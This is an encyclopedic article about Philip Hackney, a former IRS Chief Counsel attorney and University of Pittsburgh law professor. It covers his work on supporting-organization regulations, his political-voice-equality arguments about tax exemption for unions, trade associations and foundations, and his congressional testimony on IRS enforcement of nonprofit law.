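# Philip Hackney: IRS attorney and scholar of nonprofit tax law

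## Who is Philip Hackney, and how did he come to nonprofit tax law?

Philip Hackney is an American legal scholar who specializes in the federal taxation of nonprofit organizations. He is a professor of law at the University of Pittsburgh, and from 2006 to 2011 he was an attorney in the Office of Chief Counsel of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Nonprofits run much of American health care and education, and they include churches, food banks, labor unions, industry lobbies and many of the groups that pay for political advocacy. Federal law exempts most of them from income tax and makes the IRS responsible for deciding which groups qualify and checking on them afterwards. As a result, disputes about charity or about money in politics often become disputes about tax law.

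### Exemption, deduction and the four main categories

An ordinary corporation pays income tax on its profits. A tax-exempt organization, usually one that fits a category in section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code, generally pays no tax on its surplus or investment returns. The main exception is profit from a business unrelated to the organization's exempt purpose. For example, a university that ran a macaroni factory would owe tax on the factory's profits.

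The deduction for gifts is separate from an organization's own tax exemption and benefits the donor. In *Written Testimony of Philip Hackney* (2023), a statement to a House subcommittee, Hackney cited the standard way to value the deduction, which multiplies the gift by the donor's marginal tax rate (the rate on the last dollar of income). A donor with a 24 percent marginal rate who deducts a $1,000 gift saves $240 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $760 and the Treasury $240. With few exceptions, charities are the only organizations exempt under section 501(c) that can offer donors this deduction.

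Charities fall under section 501(c)(3). They must operate exclusively for religious, charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes, and none of their net earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals. They also face the tightest limits on political activity. A charity may register and educate voters, but it may not support or oppose a candidate for office. Lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation, may not form a substantial part of its activities. "Substantial" has no exact threshold, but in *Haswell v. United States* (1974), a federal court found that a group's lobbying was substantial when it made up between 16.6 and 20.5 percent of the group's spending over four years.

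Social welfare organizations, under section 501(c)(4), promote the general welfare of a community. Their donors get no charitable deduction, but the organizations can lobby without limit for their purpose. They can also do some campaign work, though how much is unsettled. Under the statute, they must operate "exclusively" for social welfare, which courts have read to rule out any other substantial purpose. Yet Hackney reported that some attorneys think spending just over 50 percent of their money on social welfare is enough.

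The Supreme Court relied on the difference between these two categories in *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying. The Court reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidize lobbying through deductible gifts and had not suppressed anyone's speech. The people who run a charity could still lobby through an affiliated social welfare organization, provided they kept the two organizations' money separate.

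Labor organizations, including unions, have their own category in section 501(c)(5). Section 501(c)(6) lists business leagues (the statute's term for trade associations), chambers of commerce, real-estate boards and professional football leagues. A trade association must work to improve conditions across a whole line of business rather than perform particular services for individual members. It can lobby without limit for that purpose, but campaign work cannot be its primary purpose. Contributions to it are not charitable gifts, although a company can deduct some payments as business expenses. Unions, trade associations and social welfare organizations can all owe a special tax if they spend money to influence elections.

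Most charities must apply to the IRS for recognition on Form 1023. Most exempt organizations, charities or not, file an annual return, usually Form 990. It reports their income and spending, and the public can generally read it.

### From political theory to tax

Hackney majored in political science at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. He was interested in political theory and how people govern themselves, according to Pitt Law's *Faculty Spotlight*, and considered an academic career in the field. Instead, he went home to Baton Rouge, where he ran a used and rare bookstore before earning a law degree from Louisiana State University (LSU) in 2001. According to his biography at GOOD, a media outlet, he was executive senior editor of the law review and graduated as a member of the Order of the Coif, an honor society for law graduates.

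At LSU he took to tax law at once. He told Pitt Law, "When I took tax law I found my family," and described the subject as a long series of small political decisions that shape communities by encouraging some conduct and discouraging other conduct. That view connects his political science studies to his later scholarship, in which his theory of tax exemption depends on whether people have an equal voice in politics.

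Hackney worked in other areas of law before turning to tax. After law school he clerked for Judge Henry A. Politz of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, in Shreveport, Louisiana. In 2002 he joined the Houston law firm Baker Botts as a corporate associate. He worked there on mergers and acquisitions, securities offerings and public companies' legal compliance, and he investigated accounting irregularities. He had wanted to teach since law school but thought he needed experience practicing law first.

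He then left corporate work for New York University, where he found his specialty, exempt organizations, and earned a master's degree in tax law in 2006. A mentor put him in touch with the IRS's principal legal adviser on the subject, and he joined the Office of Chief Counsel the same year.

### Inside the Office of Chief Counsel

The Office of Chief Counsel is the IRS's legal office. The IRS manual directs the office's lawyers to interpret the tax code from neither the government's point of view nor the taxpayer's, and not to strain the reading of a statute in the belief that this is "protecting the revenue."

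Hackney was a senior technician reviewer in the exempt organizations group. EACUBO's *Philip Hackney*, a speaker's biography from an association of college and university business officers, gives the fullest list of his duties. He oversaw the drafting of regulations and other tax guidance. He prepared briefs for the IRS in the Tax Court, where the agency's own lawyers represent it. He also advised the Justice Department lawyers who represent the government in federal district and appeals courts on tax-exemption law, and he advised the commissioner of the IRS's Tax Exempt and Government Entities division. In his testimony, Hackney added that he had helped oversee the audit program for exempt organizations.

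Chief Counsel has its own group of lawyers for tax-exempt and government entities, separate from the IRS division with nearly the same name. That division handles daily administration, including applications for exemption, and sends the letters that deny them. The IRS's *Organization Is Denied Exemption*, for instance, carries the signature of the Director of Exempt Organizations, Rulings and Agreements. Hackney's office, the Office of Associate Chief Counsel, had sole responsibility for drafting published guidance under the IRS manual as it stood in 2009. Under the IRS's *32.1.2 Procedural Requirements for Regulation Projects*, a drafting attorney or reviewer was supposed to coordinate each regulation with other legal offices, which in turn consulted the operating divisions.

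Biographical notes are the source for most of these duties, but public records document the drafting. In August 2007 the IRS's *Payout Requirements for Type III Supporting Organizations That Are Not Functionally Integrated* (2007) gave advance notice of new rules and listed Hackney as one of two people to call about them. The IRS (2009) published the proposed regulations two years later under the same title. Their drafting note names Hackney and a colleague, Don R. Spellmann, as the principal authors and adds that other Treasury and IRS staff took part.

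The subject was narrow, but a lot of money could be at stake. Tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, and foundations face extra restrictions, excise taxes and less generous deductions for their donors. At the time of the 2007 notice, individuals could deduct cash gifts to a public charity up to 50 percent of a measure close to adjusted gross income, but only up to 30 percent for gifts to a typical grantmaking foundation. A supporting organization, such as a fund that exists to benefit one university, counts as a public charity because of its tie to another public charity.

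That tie can be close or loose. A Type I supporting organization answers to the charity it supports, much like a subsidiary to its parent company. A Type II organization resembles a sister company under common control. A Type III organization only operates "in connection with" the charity. About 4,200 of the 1.4 million charities in IRS data for 2005 reported themselves as Type III.

Congress tightened the rules for this last group in the Pension Protection Act of 2006, partly out of worry that a Type III fund could hold great wealth and pass on very little of it. Under the old rules, a fund that only made grants had to pay out substantially all of its income, which the IRS took to mean at least 85 percent. A fund with $10 million in investments that produced $100,000 a year could meet this requirement by paying out $85,000. The 2009 proposal would have raised that to $500,000 by applying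 the standard for grantmaking foundations, 5 percent of the value of assets not in direct charitable use.

The proposed regulations also used worked examples to address the charity's influence over the fund. In one, a bank acts as trustee of a fund for a private university. Its representatives meet a university officer every quarter to discuss the university's needs and the fund's investments, and the fund passes the responsiveness test. In another, the bank sends three charities a payment once a year with the required paperwork and has no other contact with them, so the fund fails. Before 2006, a charitable trust could pass just by naming the charities in its governing document and giving them the legal power to enforce the trust.

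Public comments had already changed the project by then. The 2007 notice had suggested two further tests, on spending and assets, for Type III organizations that carry out a charity's work themselves, such as one that maintains parks for a community foundation. After more than 40 comments, the 2009 text relied instead on whether substantially all of the organization's activities directly furthered the charity's purposes and were activities the charity would otherwise have carried out itself. An organization could also qualify by being the parent of the charities it supported, as in a hospital system.

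After Hackney left the agency, the IRS (2013) withdrew the proposed payout rule he had helped write. According to Mondaq's *IRS Publishes Long Awaited Final Regulations for Type III Supporting Organizations*, the replacement required a fund to distribute the greater of 85 percent of its adjusted net income or 3.5 percent of its assets not used for charity. The fund in the example above would have to distribute $350,000, more than four times the old minimum but well short of the 2009 figure.

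### Louisiana and Pittsburgh

Hackney liked the work at the IRS but still wanted to teach. In 2011 he returned to LSU, where he spent seven years on the law faculty. He held the James E. & Betty M. Phillips associate professorship and taught federal income tax, partnership taxation and nonprofit organizations.

Much of his law reform work concerned Louisiana. His Pitt Law faculty profile, *Philip Hackney*, lists service on the Louisiana Tax Institute, a state board that advised on improving the tax system, and on the Louisiana Law Institute committee that revised the state's statute on limited liability companies. He is also an author of a treatise on those companies, a subject closer to his Baker Botts practice than to charity. Nationally, he sat on the advisory committee that helped Independent Sector, a membership organization for nonprofits and foundations, update its principles of good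 governance and ethical practice in 2014. Those principles are guidance for nonprofits, unlike the rules with tax consequences that came out of his IRS work.

Reporters also began to call. He told Pitt Law that exempt organizations are "sexy from a news perspective," and the attention made him think about speaking to a wider public. He gave that as his main reason for leaving LSU for the University of Pittsburgh, an institution he respected and one closer to the East Coast.

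The University of Pittsburgh School of Law advertised for a tax professor to start in the 2018–2019 academic year. Lederman (2017) posted the advertisement, *University of Pittsburgh School of Law Seeks to Hire A Tax Professor*, on a tax law blog that Hackney had helped to found. The advertisement invited applications from professors at other schools and described a program with a tax concentration, a clinic for low-income taxpayers and a peer-reviewed journal, the *Pittsburgh Tax Review*. Leiter Reports' *Lateral hires with tenure or on tenure-track, 2017-18* (2018) lists Hackney among the moves taking effect in 2018, and a Pitt Law announcement also gives that as the year he joined the faculty. The announcement was about an award he received in 2020 from the nonprofit committee of the American Bar Association's Business Law Section for outstanding academic work on the nonprofit sector.

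He is now a professor of law and teaches tax and contracts, both to law students and in online programs for people who work in other fields. He wants a businessperson in those programs to know when to ask a question about tax law, without having to master it. He traces this approach partly to Dialogue on Race Louisiana, a nonprofit that runs discussions of race over six two-hour sessions. He serves on its board, and as a facilitator there he learned that people understand an idea better when they arrive at the question themselves. He told Pitt Law that the material he teaches will change but the basic questions will stay the same.

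He is also faculty editor of the *Pittsburgh Tax Review*, which professors lead and students edit. In 2023 the journal published the papers from a Washington symposium on how apparently neutral income tax rules reinforce racial inequality. The American Tax Policy Institute (2025), which organized the event, lists Hackney among the participants.

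## Which organizations does Hackney think deserve tax exemption?

Federal law exempts food banks from income tax because they help people in need. The reason for exempting a labor union or an industry lobby is less obvious, since these groups work mainly for their own members. In his main articles, Hackney asks why the law exempts them and whether it should. His answers vary by type of organization, but they all draw on a principle he calls political voice equality, the idea that people should have an equal say in collective decisions and that tax policy should not work against this.

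### Two explanations for exemption

The usual explanation is that tax exemption is a subsidy for useful work. Markets undersupply some goods, either because the people who need them cannot pay or because people can enjoy them without paying. The government gives up some tax revenue so that nonprofits can fill the gap. But this theory offers little help in choosing among nonprofits. According to The Philanthropic Enterprise's *Philanthropy and the Federal Income Tax*, it provides no way to compare philanthropic purposes and simply assumes that all philanthropy is good.

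In 1976, the legal scholars Boris Bittker and George Rahdert argued instead that exemption was not a subsidy, because a nonprofit has no income that an income tax can sensibly measure. Suppose a soup kitchen receives $100,000 in gifts and spends it all on meals. The gifts are not earnings in the ordinary sense, and the meals are not a cost of earning anything, so its income could be zero or $100,000 depending on which items one counts. The argument is simpler for a group that serves its members. If ten neighbors each put $100 toward a shared lawn mower, nobody has made a profit. The same reasoning applies when workers or companies pool their dues to pay for services they all use.

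That reasoning applies better to dues than to investment returns. A union that owns bonds receives interest from outsiders, and the amount is easy to measure. Similarly, Halperin (2019), in *The Tax Exemption Under IRC 501c4*, saw no justification for subsidizing organizations that exist mainly to serve their members, but thought that exempting a social club's income from its own members could be consistent with an income tax. Congress already takes roughly this approach to social clubs, taxing their investment income but not their dues.

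Hackney treats tax exemption as a subsidy. In a December 2016 post on Surly Subgroup, the tax blog he helped found, he wrote that the government "effectively subsidizes" white nationalist groups that have charitable status by letting donors deduct their gifts and by exempting any income the groups earn.

The exemption for business groups began with a request from the Chamber of Commerce. According to *NFL and Income Tax* (2016), Congress accepted the Chamber's reasoning but rejected its broad wording. The Tariff Act of 1913 instead exempted nonprofit business leagues, chambers of commerce and boards of trade.

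### What the exemption is worth

For a trade association, the tax savings from exemption come mainly from investment income. Suppose an association collects $10 million a year in dues, spends all of it on services for its members, and earns another $1 million from a $20 million investment fund. If the association were taxable, its dues and spending would cancel out, but it would owe 21 percent of the investment income, or $210,000. Spending more on members would not reduce that tax much, because the tax code generally bars a taxable membership group from using losses on member services to offset investment income. As an exempt organization, it owes nothing unless it spends money on elections, which can trigger a special tax.

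The tax saving benefits the association's members. If there are 100 companies of equal size, the association can cut each one's dues by $2,100 or spend the $210,000 on lobbying at no extra cost to them. The benefit also compounds if the association reinvests everything. At 5 percent annual growth, the fund will hold about $53.1 million after 20 years, compared with about $43.4 million if each year's return were taxed at 21 percent.

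An association that has no investments and spends all its dues would gain nothing from the exemption. The subsidy therefore favors groups that have already built wealth over those that have trouble organizing.

### Labor unions

Hackney gave his fullest account of political voice equality in *Prop Up the Heavenly Chorus?* (2017). The title alludes to political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's complaint that the heavenly chorus of American interest groups sang with an upper-class accent. Tax scholars usually ask whether a rule is economically fair and efficient, but Hackney asked mainly whether it was politically fair.

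Hackney began by assuming that a democracy should aim for one person, one political voice. He used "voice" to mean the ability to help set and discuss the political agenda and to vote on the final decision. Citizens of a large modern state can rarely do all this alone, so they depend on interest groups, including unions. A tax rule that strengthens one group therefore strengthens the political voice of the people behind it.

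Some people find it much harder than others to form such a group. Everyone in an industry benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. A dozen manufacturers with millions of dollars at stake can overcome this problem more easily than a million workers with a few dollars each. Yet federal law exempts almost all nonprofit interest groups, whether they face the problem or not. Hackney concluded that the exemption subsidizes interests that would organize anyway and gives little support to weak ones. As a result, he wrote, tax policy toward unions "likely modestly harms political voice equality." His Pitt Law profile makes the stronger claim that exemption as designed generally works to devalue labor's political voice.

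Unions get the exemption too, but it can be worth more to one side than the other. Suppose a union collects $10 million in dues, like the trade association in the earlier illustration, but has no investments. With both exempt, the association has $11 million to spend and the union has $10 million. If both were taxable, the association would have $10.79 million and the union would still have $10 million. The exemption therefore widens the association's lead by $210,000. A union with a large strike fund would also benefit, so the effect depends on what unions and business groups own.

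The argument also depends on evidence that political voice is already unequal. Sachs cites several supporting studies in *The Unbundled Union*. Larry Bartels, a political scientist, found that low-income citizens as a group seemed to get no representation. Bartels and Martin Gilens, another political scientist, each considered whether other factors, such as higher political participation, explained the influence of the wealthy, and rejected that explanation. These findings concern rich and poor citizens in general and do not measure how much voice a particular union adds, or how much of it comes from a tax exemption. Hackney can argue about the direction of the effect without such a measure, but Congress would need one to set a subsidy that equalized voices.

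He considered three changes to the law:

- **End the exemption for both business and labor.** He called this a more neutral treatment.
- **Keep it for labor alone.** This could modestly correct labor's disadvantage, but he conceded that "the case is weak."
- **Let union members deduct their dues "above the line."** Workers could then claim the deduction without itemizing.

The dues proposal follows most directly from his principle, because the present rules treat companies and workers differently. A company can generally deduct its trade association dues as a business expense. When Hackney wrote, workers could deduct union dues only if they itemized, and then only the part of their dues and similar expenses that exceeded 2 percent of their income. A worker who earned $50,000 and paid $800 in dues fell short of the $1,000 threshold and could not deduct any of it.

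Congress removed even this limited deduction in the 2017 tax act and made the change permanent in 2025. The Center for American Progress (2019), a liberal think tank, pointed out that employers could still deduct what they spent on negotiating with unions and resisting unionization. At current rates, a company saves $168 in tax on $800 of deductible dues, while a worker in the 12 percent bracket would save $96 on the same amount under Hackney's proposal.

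Sherk (2021), writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute, objected to a similar $250 deduction for union dues in a House bill. Workers who paid only for their union's core work, and not for its political activities, could not claim it, so Sherk saw the deduction as an indirect subsidy for union campaigns. Hackney's case for parity with business dues answers part of this objection. But companies cannot deduct the share of their dues that an association spends on lobbying or campaigns, so real parity would put the same limit on workers. Congress could also extend the deduction to workers who pay only for the core work.

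Tax may be a weak tool for this job. Unions have been tax-exempt for more than a century and have declined anyway. White (2026), in *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, reports that they represented more than 30 percent of non-agricultural workers in the 1940s and 1950s. The figure is now below 10 percent, and around 6 percent in the private sector. Taylor (2021), in *Political Equality and First Amendment Challenges to Labor Law*, argues for laws that strengthen unions directly. Unions reduce economic inequality through bargaining and also organize political power among low-income and middle-class workers, and Taylor doubts that taxes and transfers could replace both. Hackney claimed only that tax policy does modest harm, which is compatible with labor law mattering far more.

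### Trade associations

Two years before the union article, Hackney (2015) argued more firmly in *Taxing the Unheavenly Chorus* that Congress should end business groups' exemption. His abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Should business trade associations have tax-exempt status (as they currently do)?*, starts from the subsidy theory, the theory that the government should subsidize goods the market undersupplies, such as help for the poor. Hackney argues that business lobbying is not one of these goods because business groups are already abundant.

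Turning to democracy, he argued that the data show an interest group system biased toward business and away from labor, the poor and the environment, and that exemption probably fosters some of that bias. Defenders of exemption often say that it promotes pluralism by supporting many kinds of groups. Hackney replied that exempting business groups strengthens the powerful and weakens everyone else.

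If businesses would form these associations without help, the subsidy is wasteful even if it has no political effect, so the proposal does not depend entirely on political voice equality. The voice argument adds a reason to care about the waste, but it also raises a difficulty that Hackney addressed only in the later article. Ending the exemption for business groups alone would leave unions exempt, the arrangement he called weak in 2017. Together, the two articles make a stronger case for taxing trade associations than for keeping unions exempt.

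Others want to tax trade associations for reasons that have little to do with political voice. Scott Hodge, a tax policy fellow at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, wants to tax many nonprofits he does not consider benevolent, including hospitals and credit unions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Meet the Man Who Wants to Tax Most of the Nonprofit World* cites a report by Hodge that puts nonprofits' annual revenue at $3.3 trillion. About $800 billion of that goes to groups other than public charities, such as credit unions, private foundations and trade associations.

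LeadingAge Ohio's *A Bad Tax Reform for U.S. Business Leagues* (2025), a reply to Hodge, defends the associations on the grounds that they pool expertise to protect food quality and set cybersecurity standards. Such work can benefit people outside the industry, but by Hackney's reasoning a public benefit is not enough to justify a subsidy. Food companies have their own reasons to pay for safety standards, so defenders of the exemption would need to show that companies would pay for too few without it.

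### Social welfare organizations

In *Political Justice and Tax Policy*, Hackney (2021) applied a broader version of the principle to social welfare organizations. He argued that political justice depends above all on everyone's right to an equal say in shared decisions, so a good tax policy should be politically just as well as fair, efficient and practical to administer. It should at least minimize harm to the way democracy functions, and ideally improve it.

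He tested this idea against three models of democracy. In the liberal model, people with competing interests need equal rights to pursue them. In the republican model, the public decides on common policies through dialogue within a shared tradition. In the deliberative model, which owes much to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a decision is legitimate when citizens reach it through open exchange of reasons. Hackney looked for common ground among the three so that his test would not depend on any one of them.

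Hackney offers this test in his abstract but does not say there whether Congress should repeal the exemption. The category is hard to judge as a whole because its groups differ so much. A neighborhood association might raise $100,000 from 5,000 members who pay $20 each, while an advocacy group might get the same amount from one donor. Both can qualify because the exemption does not depend on how many people support an organization, though political voice equality is a reason to treat them differently. Mayer (2019), in *A Partial Defense of 501c4s Catchall Nature*, acknowledges that critics object to the category's vagueness but partly defends its breadth.

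Hackney had earlier made a narrower argument about the same category, based on existing law rather than political equality. The law professor Benjamin Leff had suggested that marijuana sellers could organize as social welfare organizations to escape a harsh tax rule for drug businesses. In *A Response to Professor Leff's Tax Planning "Olive Branch" for Marijuana Dealers*, Hackney (2014) answered that the exemption does not cover organizations that promote illegal activity.

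### Charities under private control

More recently, Hackney has turned to charities that wealthy people control. In the introduction to a 2020 issue of the *Pittsburgh Tax Review*, he said he leaned strongly toward denying exemption to private foundations, the 501(c)(3) organizations that are not public charities. He told Philanthropy Daily that such a proposal was "shocking in some ways." He reasoned that the public should not support philanthropy it has not collectively chosen. A foundation's exemption works much like the trade association's in the earlier illustration. On $1 million of investment income, a typical foundation pays an excise tax of $13,900 instead of $210,000 in corporate tax. A reader of the interview replied that most foundations support worthy local charities, which would suffer if foundations disappeared.

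His 2026 article on the arts extends the argument to the charitable deduction. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Hackney* (2026), the National Endowment for the Arts had a budget of $207 million in 2024, while the deduction for gifts to the arts cost the government roughly $2 billion to $3.35 billion. People who earned more than $1 million accounted for 65 percent of those deductions. Hackney argues that no theory of justice supports letting wealthy donors mainly decide which art the country subsidizes. He starts from the principle that a liberal state should not favor one idea of the good life over another. He accepts that art can help citizens develop the capacities they need for self-government, but says that in that case the art to support should be chosen through inclusive democratic deliberation.

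The economist Michael Rushton heard Hackney present this work and disagreed with much of it. In *Should there be a tax deduction for donating to the nonprofit arts?*, Rushton (2026) doubted that Congress would ever raise direct arts funding enough to replace the deduction. Rushton added that donors often know the organizations well, that the public has little input into government grants either, and that anyone who wants a larger government role has to accept the government voters elect, currently Donald Trump's. Rushton did favor replacing the deduction with a credit, as Canada did in the 1980s, so that a $100 gift would save a donor the same amount of tax at any income.

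In a reply to a reader, Rushton also argued that the present policy is democratic in one sense, because Congress could abolish the deduction and has chosen not to. One answer, from Hackney's 2021 article, is that democratic justice must be present in the substance of the tax code, so a vote in Congress does not settle the matter. Hackney gave more weight to elected bodies' choices in *Public Good Through Charter Schools?* (Hackney 2023). He worried that private management companies were taking educational decisions away from communities. But he favored keeping charter schools' exemption because democratic authorities had chosen to use them, provided the schools and their managers operate democratically in some broad sense.

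### Nonprofits as a check on government

Any plan to exempt weak interests and tax strong ones would require the government to judge groups' political influence, and officials could abuse that power. In the spring of 2025, Trump threatened Harvard's tax-exempt status and accused the university of promoting a political ideology. *Symmetry and Speech* (2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that this and later threats against nonprofits violate the First Amendment. Hackney's proposals concern whole categories of organization, not their opinions, but exempting labor alone would still require Congress to decide whose voice was too weak. The option he called more neutral, ending the exemption for both business and labor, would avoid that choice.

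Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, gives more weight to nonprofits' independence from the state. In an essay due to appear in 2027, he asks how they check government power. Eyal (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, describes ways Hemel identifies besides the familiar ones of suing and lobbying. Planned Parenthood can limit the effect of abortion restrictions by providing health care, even when its lawsuits fail. Catholic foster care agencies became so important to state child welfare systems that they could win exemptions from antidiscrimination rules. Nonprofits also teach people what Hemel, in the abstract on TaxProf Blog, calls the "art of losing," without which power cannot change hands peacefully.

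Hemel and Hackney agree that one problem with the charitable deduction is that it gives larger benefits to people with higher incomes and can magnify their political voice. Hemel suggests that a flat credit might fit his account better. But he also values tax subsidies that last longer than annual appropriations, because they can protect a government's critics from retaliation. That is a reason to be wary of Hackney's preference for collective control, which a majority could use against groups it dislikes.

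Hackney and Hemel also differ over how nonprofits should run themselves. Hackney wants charter schools to operate democratically. Hemel thinks a hierarchical organization can sometimes serve democracy better. His example is the Catholic Church, where powerful politicians such as Nancy Pelosi could not dictate religious outcomes. Trade associations are a harder case for Hemel's approach. A business lobby that sues a federal agency also checks the government, but if Hackney is right that businesses would organize without a subsidy, the lobby could still sue while paying tax.

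## How does Hackney think nonprofits should be regulated?

The IRS has to check that more than a million tax-exempt organizations meet the conditions of their exemption. Hackney thinks the agency should keep this job but does it badly, mostly because Congress gives it too little money and support. In *Keep Charitable Oversight in the IRS*, he rejected calls to give charity regulation to another body, arguing that the IRS would then lose track of money placed in charities, making it easier for wealthy people to use them as tax or political shelters.

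### Who should write the rules

In 2006 Senator Charles Grassley complained that some people were exploiting vague law to enrich themselves through tax-exempt groups. Over the next few years Congress passed detailed requirements for credit counseling organizations, supporting organizations and nonprofit hospitals. In *Charitable Organization Oversight*, Hackney (2015) asked whether Congress should regulate charities through such detailed requirements.

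He drew on a long-running debate among legal scholars about rules and standards. A rule settles in advance what people may do, while a standard leaves an official or judge to decide afterwards. The limits on charities' lobbying include both. The general limit, that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, is a standard. But a charity can choose instead to follow a rule that sets a dollar limit based on its spending. Under that rule, a small charity that spends $400,000 a year knows it can spend up to $80,000, or 20 percent, on lobbying. Under the standard, 20 percent falls within the range that the court in *Haswell* found too high.

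Rules are predictable, but they often apply to the wrong cases. Suppose Congress required every charitable fund to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year. The rule would penalize a fund that was saving for a new hospital wing, and it would miss one that paid out on time but overpaid its managers.

Hackney found good reasons for both standards and rules. Whether an organization is charitable depends on everything it does over a year, and ideas of charity change, which favors standards. But the sector is large and rich, the IRS has few people to oversee it, and many charities lack expert advice, which favors rules. He decided that the system needed some rules to be workable, but the IRS should write most of them. Its staff handle cases every day and can correct a rule that works badly. He wanted them to rely on revenue rulings, which are published statements of how the law applies to a set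 of facts, because regulations take longer to write and are harder to change. Congress could still set simple procedures, regulate specific acts common to all charities, or remove a whole category of organizations from charitable status.

His work at the IRS gives this view some support. Congress tightened the law on supporting organizations in 2006, but the payout rule that replaced the one he helped draft did not take effect until December 2012. The slow process did let public comments improve the regulations, while the public usually has no chance to comment on revenue rulings before they are issued. Hackney left it to another article to consider whether the IRS should have to invite comments on those rulings.

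He conceded that his plan would give unelected officials a lot of discretion, but argued that Congress, the president and the courts can all check them. That discretion fits awkwardly with his theory of exemption, which rests on people having an equal say. Other experts suggested larger changes. Roger Colinvaux attributed the sector's scandals to reliance on one loose standard and proposed restructuring federal charity regulation, while Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer raised the possibility of moving enforcement to a new independent agency.

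### The Tea Party applications

IRS discretion had already become a national controversy in 2012 and 2013, when members of Congress and conservative groups accused the agency of targeting Tea Party organizations. Most of these organizations were seeking recognition as social welfare organizations. In May 2013 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's watchdog, faulted the agency for using groups' names or policy positions to select applications for closer review.

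In a footnote to *Should the IRS Never "Target" Taxpayers?* (2015), Hackney stated that he was at Chief Counsel from August 2006 to April 2011 and did not work on any Tea Party cases. His last months there overlapped with the start of the period Senate investigators later examined (2010 to 2013).

He argued that the inspector general's criticism was too sweeping and gave two hypothetical cases. In the first, IRS agents find that several applicants called Acme Charity or Acme Foundation are cheating the parents of disabled children. Failing to search for other applicants with those names would probably be malpractice. In the second, ten groups called New Charity apply to do something new, and the IRS is unsure how the law treats it. Nobody suspects the groups of wrongdoing, but sending all ten applications to the same agents would help ensure consistent decisions.

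Hackney concluded that the IRS had not broken any law in the real cases. No statute told it how to review applications. The Supreme Court lets agencies be somewhat selective in enforcement unless they choose their targets by an unjustifiable standard, such as race or religion. A challenger would generally have to show that the IRS had both singled out one group and enforced the law against it alone, and the evidence suggested that it had also selected many other organizations. But Hackney did find mismanagement and an ethical failure, because the staff had not taken enough care in a matter involving freedom of speech. He proposed that the IRS keep screening by name but document an unbiased process whenever applications raise constitutional questions.

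Hackney's invented cases leave out the hardest feature of the real ones, which is that a group's name can indicate its beliefs. Officials who search for "Tea Party," unlike those who search for "Acme," are sorting applicants partly by viewpoint. Grouping similar applications is also harmless only if the agency then handles them promptly. In October 2017 the IRS settled a lawsuit by conservative groups and apologized, admitting that it had been wrong to screen them by name or policy position and to subject them to long delays.

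Later investigations further supported his finding that the IRS had not acted against only one side. In his 2022 Senate testimony, Hackney cited a 2017 report in which the inspector general concluded that the agency had treated conservative and liberal groups the same way. He added that a bipartisan Senate Finance Committee investigation had reached a similar conclusion in 2015. The Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse (2022), the Democrat who chaired the hearing, called the affair a "fake scandal." Hackney's article does not support that description, because the IRS could have treated both sides equally but carelessly.

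### Too few people to enforce the law

Hackney argued in 2018 that the IRS's budget was the bigger scandal, in an article for The Conversation, which publishes academics writing for general readers. He has also written for the public with Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, with whom he shares an author page at Philanthropy Daily.

He took the argument about enforcement to two congressional subcommittees, one of the Senate Finance Committee on May 4, 2022, and one of the House Ways and Means Committee on December 13, 2023. He told both that the tax law on nonprofits and politics was "justifiable" and that the failure lay in enforcing it. The figures in his written statements include these:

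| Measure | 2010 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| IRS staff for exempt organizations (full-time equivalent) | 889 | About 550 (2019) |
| Applications reviewed | More than 65,000 | More than 136,000 (2022) |
| Applications rejected | 517 | 86 (2022) |
| Share of returns examined | About 0.38% | 0.15% at best (2019) |
| Assets of charities filing Form 990 | $2.9 trillion | $4.8 trillion (2019) |

The IRS rejected about one application in 126 in 2010 and about one in 1,600 in 2022. Hackney warned that rejection counts can be misleading because many applicants withdraw before the agency turns them down. A transfer of employees to Chief Counsel accounted for part of the fall in staff, but he calculated that it could not account for most of it. To clear its backlog, the IRS had meanwhile introduced a short online application for small charities. Critics, including the agency's Taxpayer Advocate, worried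 that it made fraud easier.

Hackney told the senators it was "laughable" to think that so few IRS staff could make nonprofits follow the law through audits. He asked Congress for a larger IRS budget, and in 2023 he urged it to protect what remained of the $80 billion in extra funding it had given the agency the year before. He also suggested that the IRS take the cheaper step of comparing social welfare organizations' Form 990s with their Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings and investigating mismatches. Some of these organizations report campaign spending to the FEC but none on Form 990.

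Other problems need a change in the law. The boundary between discussing an issue and campaigning for a candidate is hard to draw. The IRS proposed to deny social welfare status to Crossroads GPS, a group associated with the Republican strategist Karl Rove, because many of its advertisements looked like campaigning, but the IRS appeals office reversed the decision. The IRS proposed clearer regulations for social welfare organizations in 2013, but since 2016 Congress has used spending bills to block them. The 2022 version froze the standards as they stood on January 1, 2010, before the Tea Party dispute. Hackney wanted Congress to lift the ban.

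He also wanted to end a tax advantage for donors who give stock. Suppose a donor paid $100,000 for shares now worth $1 million. If the donor gives them to a political organization, such as a campaign committee, the law treats the $900,000 gain as income, and the tax is $180,000 at a 20 percent capital gains rate. A donor who gives the same shares to a social welfare organization or trade association owes nothing on the gain. Hackney proposed treating the two gifts alike. The special tax on these groups' election spending does not offset the advantage, because it applies only to the smaller of that spending and the group's net investment income, so a group that spends $10 million on campaigns and has no investment income owes none.

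Scott Walter, president of the Capital Research Center and a conservative witness at the Senate hearing, thought the subcommittee should focus on charities instead. He told the senators that charities had supplied a "river of money" worth about $20 billion in the 2018 election cycle, according to MinistryWatch's *Senate Hearing Examines Political Role of Tax-Exempt Organizations*. But in *Oral Testimony to Senate Finance Subcommittee on Taxation and IRS Oversight*, Walter (2022) agreed with the Democrats' witnesses that Congress should examine several types of exempt groups, and that groups across the political spectrum behave similarly.

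Hackney's House testimony the next year shows where he would disagree with Walter. He told the subcommittee that charities may register voters and help them get to the polls, and that whether a charity broke the law should not depend on the party balance of the people it reaches. A charity would break the law by, for example, turning away people from one party. On this view, a large total for charities' political work is not by itself evidence of abuse.

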